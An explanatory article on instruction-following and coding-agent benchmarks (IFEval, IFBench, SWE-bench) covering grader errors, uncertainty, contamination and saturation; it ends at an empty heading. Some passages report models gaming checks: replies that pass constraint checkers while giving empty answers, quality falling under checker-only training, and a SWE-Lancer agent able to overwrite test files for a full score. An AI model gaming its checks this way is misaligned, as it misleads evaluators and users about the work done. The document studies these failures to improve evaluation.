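# Benchmarks of instruction following and software engineering agents: validity and contamination

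## What these benchmarks measure and how a score can mislead

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for grading the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and customers use the scores to compare models and follow progress. Instruction-following benchmarks test whether a model obeys explicit requirements, such as a word limit. Software engineering benchmarks test whether an agent can repair or extend an existing program. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, opening files, editing them and running commands. In the most widely used benchmarks of both kinds, programs grade the answers. This makes the scores inexpensive to produce and repeatable, but a score may not reflect the quality of the work.

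### An instruction and a repair

IFEval is a widely used test of instruction following. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built its 541 prompts from 25 types of constraint, which are explicit requirements that a simple program can check as met or not met. One prompt, reproduced on Inspect Evals' *IFEval* page, asks for a summary of the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words. The summary must contain no commas and must highlight at least three sections with markdown asterisks.

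*IFEval*, in the documentation for another testing tool, EvalScope, shows how the same item is stored. The record contains the prompt, the names of three checks, and the values they need: "at least" and 300 for the word count, and 3 for the highlights. The field for a reference answer is empty. The program grades a reply by counting the words, looking for a comma, and counting the highlighted phrases. It returns true or false for each check, and none of them tests what the reply says about the Count of Tripoli.

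*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 repository tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each task gives the agent an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and a snapshot of the project's code from before anyone had resolved it. The agent submits a patch, which is a set of code changes, and tests hidden from the agent determine whether the patch counts as correct. The reference solution, called the gold patch, is the human-written fix that the project merged.

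One of these tasks concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python the closing `$` matches just before a final line break as well as at the very end of the text. The gold patch replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, on two lines of one file. Grosse had also suggested changing the opening `^` to `\A`, but a Django contributor confirmed that the two behave alike here and left `^` in place.

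*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an agent fixing this bug. The agent searched for the file, found both patterns and edited them as Grosse had suggested. Two of its test scripts failed because Django's settings were missing, so it wrote a third that tested the patterns on their own and confirmed that both now rejected a trailing line break. The patch is worded differently from the gold patch but has the same effect.

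OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) divides the hidden tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is applied, as evidence that the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, as evidence that the patch has broken nothing else. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's test file, contains examples of both. Its two username tests require Django to reject a name with a trailing line break, so the old code would fail them. Other tests in the file check that Django rejects short and common passwords, and these should still pass after the username pattern is fixed.

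The Django bug is small for a SWE-bench task. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the gold patch changes about 33 of them. The median task has 51 further tests to check that existing functions still work. An agent's score is its resolved rate, the share of tasks on which its patch passes every required test. Since 2024, most developers have reported that score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened by hand.

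### When the grader is wrong

A grader can mark a correct solution wrong (a false fail) or a wrong solution correct (a false pass). Small changes to the Django tests would produce either error.

A test that compared the text of the new pattern with the gold patch, character by character, would be overly strict. It would reject the agent's `\A` version, which works just as well, over a detail that the task never stated. If the tests also required a maximum length for usernames, which the issue does not mention, the task would be underspecified, and a correct fix for the reported bug would fail. If the tests checked only one of the two patterns, they would have low coverage, and an agent that fixed that pattern but forgot the other would pass.

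Instruction checkers can also fail correct replies and pass incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, it adds asterisks, and a plain text comparison reports a failure. To fix this, they add a second, looser score that also checks the reply with the asterisks, first line or last line removed. This score can pass replies that break an instruction, since cutting a line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit.

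A little algebra shows what these errors do to a total. Let *s* be the true solve rate, the share of tasks that the agent really solves. Let *f* be the false-fail rate, the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and *p* the false-pass rate, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Passing grades come from two places. Correct solutions make up *s* of all tasks, and a fraction 1 − *f* of them pass. Wrong solutions make up 1 − *s*, and a fraction *p* of them pass. Therefore

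observed score = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*p*.

Take an agent that truly solves 70% of tasks, and a grader that rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of wrong ones. The observed score is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the grades would divide like this:

| | Graded correct | Graded wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 315 | 35 | 350 |
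| Wrong solutions | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 345 | 155 | 500 |

The grader misjudged 65 solutions, or 13% of them, but the total is off by only one percentage point because the 35 false fails and 30 false passes almost cancel. Nearly a quarter of the recorded failures are correct solutions. Nobody who saw only the 69% score would suspect either kind of error. An audit that looked for only one kind would also mislead. If auditors counted the false passes as failures but left the false fails uncorrected, the score would drop to 63%, further from the true score.

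The errors nearly cancel here only because the agent's true solve rate is 70%. The formula can be rearranged as *p* + *s*(1 − *f* − *p*), which is 0.20 + 0.70*s* with these error rates. An agent that truly solves 30% of the tasks would score 41%, one that solves 95% would score 86.5%, and one that solves all of them would score 90%. The grader therefore overstates the performance of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. It also shrinks the differences between agents, so a real gap of ten points appears as seven.

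This calculation treats *f* and *p* as the same for every model, but in practice they can vary. A model that happens to use the function names that overly strict tests expect will get fewer false fails than an equally capable model that uses other names, which can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

### Chance

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark score is uncertain because the tasks are a small sample of those the benchmark's makers could have chosen. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For an observed score *q* on *n* independent tasks, it is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.5 points, to each side of the score, from 76.5% to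 83.5%.

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77%. If each had taken a separate set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points and the 95% interval would be 3 points plus or minus 5.1, so B might well be the better model. But usually both models attempt the same tasks, so their results can be paired. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help show which model is better, so only the tasks that exactly one model solves count. If A alone solves 25 tasks and B alone solves 10, the lead is still 15 tasks in 500, but its standard error is now about 1.2 points and the interval is 3 points plus or minus 2.3, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted.

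The formula also assumes that the results are independent, but some are not. When an IFEval prompt has three constraints, all three apply to the same reply, so one bad reply may break them all. Inspect Evals therefore groups constraints by prompt when it computes the standard error of a per-constraint score. Adding tasks reduces the standard error but doesn't correct false fails and false passes, so a benchmark of 50,000 tasks with the grader from the worked example would still give a score very close to 69%.

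### What a correct grade can still hide

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A 300-word string of nonsense with no commas and three highlighted phrases would satisfy every check on the Raymond III item. Those grades would be correct, but they would not measure how well a model does what people ask. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) tested a dummy model that prints the same text whatever the prompt. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model.

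Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts performance in the setting people care about. A company that picks the coding agent with the higher resolved rate assumes that its engineers will also accept more of that agent's patches. They may not, because engineers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which tests seldom check.

Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark tasks, their solutions, or close variants of either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. Contamination takes three forms that need different remedies.

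- **The exact item.** The training data contain the benchmark's own prompt or task, perhaps with its tests or answer. Developers can search their data for the text and remove it, and benchmark makers can keep some items private.
- **The gold patch or the repository.** A model that has read a recent version of Django has seen `\Z` in the username pattern, whether or not it ever met SWE-bench. Deleting the benchmark's files from the training data would not help. Tasks from private code, or from fixes made after the training data end, would.
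- **The template.** Here every test prompt is new to the model, but the model has practised on others built to the same plan. Zhou and Shbita point to a training set for the open model Tulu 3 that follows the same structure as IFEval. A search for copied text would find nothing. Only constraints of an unfamiliar type can show whether the skill is general.

Even if an agent never saw the merged fix in training, it may find the fix during the evaluation, for instance in the project's later history or on the web. This is a separate problem, which testers can address by limiting what the agent can access.

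A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so close to its ceiling, which can be below 100%, that it no longer separates them. At the error rates in the worked example, agents that truly solve 95% and 99% of tasks would score 86.5% and 89.3%. If each agent were tested on a separate set of 500 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would be 2.8 points plus or minus 4.0, too wide to rule out a tie. When the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

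A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, a prompt and a working loop, and it can matter as much as the model. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. A simple scaffold can also score well. The SWE-bench website reports that one with 100 lines of Python reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. Testers also run different tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses the 484 tasks that work on its own machines, and that it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A resolved rate therefore measures a model in a particular setup, and figures from different sources may differ because of their scaffolds.

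### What researchers ask of a benchmark

Two works from 2025 turned concerns of this kind into checklists. For the broader one, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to define the ability being measured and to keep other abilities from affecting the score. A strict output format, for example, can lower the score of a model that reasons well. The tasks should represent the whole range the benchmark claims to cover, and makers who reuse older material should state its weaknesses. The checklist also includes contamination tests, a reserve of unpublished items, uncertainty estimates for all main scores, and a study of why models fail. Makers should also argue explicitly that the tasks and scoring fit the ability they defined.

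Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' judgements were not perfectly reliable, as a second reading of 46 papers produced only moderate agreement. The selection also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Statistical reporting was rare enough that the finding holds despite both limitations.

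Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, deal with agents in particular. They set two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded, which in the notation above requires *f* and *p* both to be zero. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist translates the conditions into practical steps:

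- **For the task,** state the versions of the tools, clear away leftovers from earlier runs, freeze the environment, keep the reference answers out of the agent's reach, and supply an automatic solver that proves the task possible.
- **For the grader,** have people verify the tests, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise.
- **For the report,** estimate the effect of known flaws, give statistical significance, and include the score of a trivial agent.

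The last of these items takes little effort and can expose flaws in a benchmark. On the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed because those tasks asked for something impossible and the grader checked only that the database had not changed. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues also found errors that made scores too low. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section had broken when the live websites changed, so a leading open agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low. Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in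 their reporting.

A good mark on the checklist is weaker evidence than a bad one. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified all ten points for task validity, partly because every task comes with a merged fix, which they took as proof that an agent can solve it. But the benchmark's makers chose each task's tests from those that the merged fix passes, so the fix shows that the tests accept one solution, not how many other correct solutions they would reject.

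## IFEval: instructions that a program can check

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval to avoid the drawbacks of the usual graders of instruction following. Human graders are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and language models make mistakes when they grade other models. IFEval therefore includes only constraints that a short program can check, such as a length of 450 to 500 words, and leaves out instructions that need a judge, such as "write with a funny tone".

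### The prompts

The 25 types of constraint fall into nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word at least three times |
| Language | 1 | Reply only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Give exactly four bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
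| Letter case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Attaching constraints to requests at random can produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. It also repeats the same phrasing, so a model might do well only because it knows that phrasing. After attaching one to three random constraints to each base request, Zhou and colleagues therefore used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, had a model reword the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that the 541 finished prompts contain 834 constraints, or about 1.5 each.

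Some errors survived the hand check. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list 49 prompts that they corrected before using the benchmark. Most of the corrections were small. To 29 prompts that required all capitals or all lowercase, they added that the reply should be in English, which the checker also required. Eleven prompts had worse faults. Five contradicted their checkers. For example, one required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker accepted only replies with fewer than six. The other six were impossible to satisfy, such as a prompt that required the model to repeat a request containing commas without using any commas. Since no reply that follows the prompt can pass these 11, a model that followed instructions perfectly would score at most about 98% on the original set.

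### Four scores from the same replies

IFEval reports scores at two levels, each with a strict and a loose version. The instruction-level score is the share of all constraints that the replies meet. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts whose reply meets every constraint. The strict version checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. The loose version checks eight forms of the reply, made by removing any combination of the asterisks, first line and last line, or none of them. It counts a constraint as met if any form passes.

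Here are four invented replies:

| Constraints in the prompt | Reply | Met (strict) | Met (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the whole reply in double quotation marks | Starts with the line "Sure, here it is:", then the quoted text | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| No commas; at least three highlighted sections | Does both | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Fewer than 100 words; include "harbour" | 104 words with "harbour", ending in an eight-word farewell on its own line | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
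| A title; exactly four bullet points; "tide" at least three times | A title, four bullet points, "tide" twice | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The strict score is 5/8 (62.5%) at the instruction level and 1/4 (25%) at the prompt level. The loose scores are 7/8 (87.5%) and 3/4 (75%). The loose check ignores a harmless opening line in the first reply, but it also passes the third reply, which was too long.

The four scores are closer together on the full benchmark. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it scored 76.9% (prompt-level strict), 79.3% (prompt-level loose), 83.6% (instruction-level strict) and 85.4% (instruction-level loose). A reader who doesn't know which score a publication used could still be off by more than eight points. Dong and colleagues use the prompt-level strict score, as do the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026)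 averages all four, which would give GPT-4 81.3%.

Testers also differ in which text they check. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a test suite that runs the checks on the reasoning as well. If an instruction forbids commas, a model can then fail because of a comma in its reasoning, even if its answer has none. Scores from that suite aren't comparable with scores for final answers alone.

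### What the checks miss

One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well. If it also required the word "pillow" at least three times, a reply that only repeated "pillow" 400 times would pass both checks and raise all four IFEval scores.

Some real items are even easier to pass without doing the task. Zhou and Shbita cite a prompt that asks for a story told from a man's perspective, with some conversation, using the letter "i" no more than twice. The program only counts that letter, so a reply of one letter passes. The dummy model described earlier scored close to GPT-2 in a similar way, because a fixed string such as "AAA" contains no commas or forbidden words and stays under any word limit. The scale therefore starts near 18 in practice rather than 0, and GPT-2's score is hardly evidence that it can follow instructions.

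Strong models sometimes give replies similar to "AAA". In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied frontier models on IFBench, a later benchmark with different constraints but the same kind of checker. Three language models rated how well each reply answered the underlying request on a scale from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request without an added constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

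Models with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers. They answered well when the constraints were removed, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. A requirement for five numbers doesn't force a model to drop its explanation, although an awkward constraint can spoil even a careful answer. Training can make the problem worse. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded five small-model configurations only for passing constraint checks, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9% and average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

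One remedy is to grade the content too, as *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) does with a language model as judge. A neatly formatted but empty document then scores close to zero. However, a language model is a less dependable grader than a program. The judge in *LIFT* had an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotations, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by five to nine points, though the ranking of models barely changed. IFEval's programs always give the same verdict on the same reply, but only because they don't check the content.

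### Ten versions of each prompt

Dong and colleagues asked whether a model that passes an IFEval prompt also passes close variants of it. They first ran a pilot on word counts, using 48 IFEval prompts that set a length. They varied the wording ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number, from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10, and ran the resulting 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Small changes in the number could make many replies fail, as when "at most 600" became "at most 610". Any reply that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the new failures reflect the model's erratic control of length rather than a harder task. "Around" gave the most trouble, and the larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too.

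They then extended all 541 prompts into a benchmark called IFEval++. A language model wrote nine variants of each, which they call cousin prompts, three by each of these methods:

- **Rephrasing** changes the wording and keeps the task and constraints.
- **Distractor addition** adds a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraints.
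- **Reconfiguration** changes a value, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". If the constraint has no value to change, as with JSON format, the task changes instead.

A variant may contradict itself or no longer match its checker. To catch such cases, Dong and colleagues gave another language model the code of the checking functions and told it to flag anything doubtful. On prompts with planted errors, this validity checker caught 898 of 900 in development and 2,997 of 3,000 in a further test. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to spot. Even a few would matter, because a group is impossible to pass if any of its variants is flawed. If one variant in 200 were flawed, this would affect about 4% of the groups.

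The new measure, reliable@k, equals 1 for a group of *k* related prompts if the model's replies to all *k* pass, and 0 if any fails. The benchmark score is the average over the groups. With *k* = 1 and only the original prompts, it is ordinary accuracy. With *k* = 10, a model must pass the original and all nine cousins.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 did best, passing 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of the groups, a relative fall of 18.3%. The largest relative fall was 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%, for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

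Some rankings also changed. Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts and seventh on reliable@10. It scored lower than Qwen3-8B on the original prompts (84.3% to 87.6%) but higher on reliable@10 (61.6% to 58.8%). However, the models ranked second to eighth on reliable@10 are only 2.2 points apart, and each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the order within that group could easily be due to chance.

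### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Passing ten prompts in a row is harder than passing one, even if the wording makes no difference. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its errors were independent, it would pass all ten with probability 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66. Those errors alone would produce a fall of 30 points, compared with GPT-5's actual fall of 17.5 points.

The table gives the same calculation for other models. The last column comes from a separate experiment. Dong and colleagues gave four models each original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the replies, and counted how often all ten replies passed.

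| Model | Original prompts | All ten, if errors were independent | Ten versions (reliable@10) | Same prompt ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 65.8% | 78.4% | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 43.9% | 71.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 26.6% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20.2% | 52.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4.3% | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% | – |

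Every model scored higher than expected if errors were independent, which means that errors cluster. A model fails several versions of some prompts and none of many others. The expected score assumes that the cousins are as easy as the originals. If they are harder, the expected score would be even lower, and the evidence for clustering would be stronger.

The errors are also concentrated in certain types of constraint. Averaged over six leading models, the pass rate for adding a title fell only from 99.1% on single prompts to 96.0% on all ten. For JSON format it fell from 92.5% to 56.8%, and for writing entirely in capitals from 79.7% to 38.7%. Dong and colleagues had to correct more of the original prompts for letter case than for any other type of constraint, so mismatches between prompt and checker may account for some of the drop for capitals.

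The 61.8% figure is therefore easy to misread. It compares passing one prompt with passing ten. If errors were independent, Qwen3-0.6B's relative fall would have been 99%, so the size of its fall mostly reflects how often it already fails. Accuracy on the reformulated prompts fell by much less than 61.8%, although Zhou and Shbita cite that figure as the amount by which IFEval scores can drop when prompts are reformulated.

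The repeated prompts provide a fairer baseline. For the three Qwen models in that experiment, more than half of the fall appeared with no change to the prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, a little under a third did. The remaining gap of 12 to 18 points is a better estimate of what varying the prompt adds, but it is still rough, because the repeated runs used random sampling and the runs on cousin prompts did not. The gap is also not all due to wording, since six of the nine cousins add a constraint or change the task.

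### Have models memorised the wording?

The rephrased prompts come closest to testing for memorisation, because they contain the same request in new words. GPT-5 passed both the original and a rephrased version in 93.3% of groups. Its accuracy on the rephrased prompts must be at least that high, so the new wording lowered its accuracy by at most 2.6 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, the limit is 2.5 points. A model that relied on memorised replies to the published prompts would have lost far more. For Qwen3-0.6B, the limit is 10.5 points.

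A low reliable@10 score can't show whether a model has memorised the original wording or is merely inconsistent, because either would lower the score. A more direct test would compare average accuracy on the originals and on equally difficult new versions. Memorisation, unlike inconsistency alone, would make accuracy higher on the originals.

The cousin prompts also keep the same 25 types of constraint, so testing with them can't reveal whether a model was trained on IFEval's template. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,600 other cousin prompts, after removing exact matches with the test set, and its reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%. Training on general instruction data slightly lowered it. A high reliable@10 is therefore evidence that a model is consistent on familiar constraints, but that consistency may come from training for the test.

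### Who still reports IFEval

IFEval remains common in late 2026, especially for small models. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 151 models with scores from 6.2 to 96.8. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, ranks second with a score that its developer, Liquid AI, published in November. The site doesn't record who measured the top score or with what setup. In June, LLM Stats, a similar site, listed Qwen3.5-27B as the best open model, at 95.0%. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a compact model for robots and other devices, uses IFEval alongside two newer tests. Researchers also use it to compare training methods on older models, which still have room to improve. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B passed 380 of the 541 prompts, or 70.2%.

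The benchmark is close to saturated for the strongest models. A score of 95% on 541 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 points on either side, and the faulty items put the ceiling near 98%. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made IFBench, reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses IFBench instead of IFEval.

A model can score near-perfectly on IFEval and still fail other formatting instructions. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on program-checked tasks that spread up to three constraints over a conversation of four to ten user turns. The best model met every constraint in only 48.4% of tasks. Conversation length made no detectable difference. Each additional constraint lowered the pass rate, but models often failed even single constraints, which came from IFBench rather than IFEval.

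## IFBench: whether the skill carries over to new constraints

IFEval++ uses the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, so a model trained on those types could do well on both tests and still follow other kinds of instruction badly. IFBench, which Ai2 released in July 2025, tests for this with constraints that IFEval doesn't contain.

### Practising the template

Training on IFEval's constraint types is a form of contamination that can raise a model's score even if the training data includes none of the benchmark's prompts. The constraint types and the programs that check them are public, so a developer can attach instructions such as "use no commas" or "write at least 350 words" to a large collection of ordinary requests, have a model answer them, and train on the replies that pass.

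*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes training data made for this purpose as the most common way to improve precise instruction following. It gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers reported combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. The practice is legitimate, since users do want models to respect word limits, but it leaves open whether a model with a high score could follow a new type of constraint as well as the 25 it was trained on.

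### How IFBench works

Pyatkin and colleagues asked people outside their team what constraints they had tried with language models, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept those that a Python program could easily check. The resulting 58 constraint types fall into seven categories.

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
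| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |
| Count | 9 | Make every fourth word French |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence two words longer than the last |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed |

The custom items are complete prompts. For the other categories, the team added one or two constraints to a real user's request from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The team used requests that WildChat's makers had not published, so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. Annotators then checked that each constraint suited its request, because a constraint about code, for example, makes no sense in a request for a summary. The test has 300 prompts, with strict and loose scoring similar to IFEval's.

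In the single-turn form, the model gets the request and the constraint together. In the multi-turn form, it gets a request and an answer to it, and must rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. One version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9% in the single-turn form and 71.7% in the multi-turn form. If the two forms contain a similar mix of constraints, revising a finished answer is much easier than meeting the constraint from the start.

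### Scores at launch and since

When IFBench came out, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. Ai2's own small model TÜLU-3-8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Those scores are now far out of date. In May 2026 Ai2 published results from Artificial Analysis in which Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Small open models have also improved. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report from Meta, gives 77.0% for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, 76.0% for Gemma4-31B and 70.8% for Qwen3.6-27B.

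The top score has hardly moved since the spring. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first in late 2026, at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. Artificial Analysis runs 294 of the prompts five times each. With that many prompts, a score near 83% could have a standard error as large as 2.2 points, so the three models are effectively tied.

It is less clear whether IFBench is saturated. In May, Ai2 wrote that it wasn't, and quoted an Artificial Analysis employee saying that new frontier models still didn't always do well on it. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for overall ability, "due to saturation", though it still tests new models on it. Yet the leading models' scores in Ai2's list differed widely. Three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, more than 20 points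 below Grok, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of the Intelligence Index. IFBench therefore still separated models in May, but its ranking had little to do with their general ability.

### Training with the checker as reward

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether training could improve performance on new constraints. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a person or another model, scores the replies. The model writes 16 replies to each prompt, and the program scores each one by the constraints it meets. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like those that scored above average for that prompt.

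The training prompts combined ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 more types written for training. Prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than prompts with fewer, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

| Version of TÜLU-3-8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
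| Starting point | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on constraint checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checks and a quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The figures in the first two rows come from the paper's tables. The paper's introduction compares the trained model's IFBench score of 45.9% with 28.9% for the finished TÜLU-3-8B, but training began from an earlier version of that model.

The 19-point gain on IFBench is weaker evidence of a general skill than it appears, because some of the training constraints in IFTrain closely resemble the test constraints. Both sets include a constraint to use a keyword as a given word of a given sentence. IFTrain also requires a palindrome where IFBench requires ten, and a copy of the text between two character positions where IFBench uses word positions. Scores in the words category, which includes the shared constraint and the palindromes, rose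 from 7.0% to 48.1%, while scores in the counting category rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

### Overfitting or a harder test

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores on the two benchmarks can't establish this, because IFBench is also harder. Its developers deliberately included difficult constraints, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, which would be hard even for a model that had never been trained for IFEval.

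Experiments that change the training but keep the same test are better evidence, because the difficulty stays constant. In one, the team trained TÜLU-3-8B on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but the number of IFEval types affected IFBench scores less. Practice on IFEval's types therefore improved the IFEval score more than the general skill, as expected from contamination by template.

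A second experiment kept the constraint types but changed the numbers in them. For the constraint "at most *N* sentences", for example, the training prompts used values from 20 to 40 and the test prompts used values from 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better. This suggests the models had partly learned particular values rather than how to obey any limit. Another, simpler reason may be that many replies have fewer than 20 sentences anyway, so a limit of 30 would teach a model very little.

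In a third experiment, the team removed IFEval's constraint categories from the training one at a time. IFEval scores fell most when length or keyword constraints were removed, so training on the other categories didn't fully make up for the loss. Removing letter case or format constraints made almost no difference. The format result is little evidence of transfer, because the model already met 94.2% of format constraints before the training.

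Reinforcement learning's advantage over the main alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is also much smaller on IFBench than on IFEval. DPO trains a model on pairs of good and bad replies. With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 300 prompts.

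Other results support the view that IFBench is simply harder. TÜLU-3-8B began 55.6 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval, and it was still 47.6 points lower after training on 54 types of constraint, some of them very close to IFBench's. Reasoning before answering also seemed to help only on IFBench. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason before answering, scored 53.7% on IFBench and 87.8% on IFEval. The instruction-tuned version, which didn't reason first, scored 45.9% and 89.1%. The two runs also started from different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

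Both explanations are therefore partly right. Training on the template raises IFEval scores more than it improves the underlying skill, but the gap between the benchmarks doesn't measure how much more. For most of the commercial models, that gap is the paper's only evidence of overfitting. A cleaner test would need new constraints as difficult as IFEval's. Their difficulty could perhaps be matched by testing both sets on a model trained on neither.

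### What the training costs

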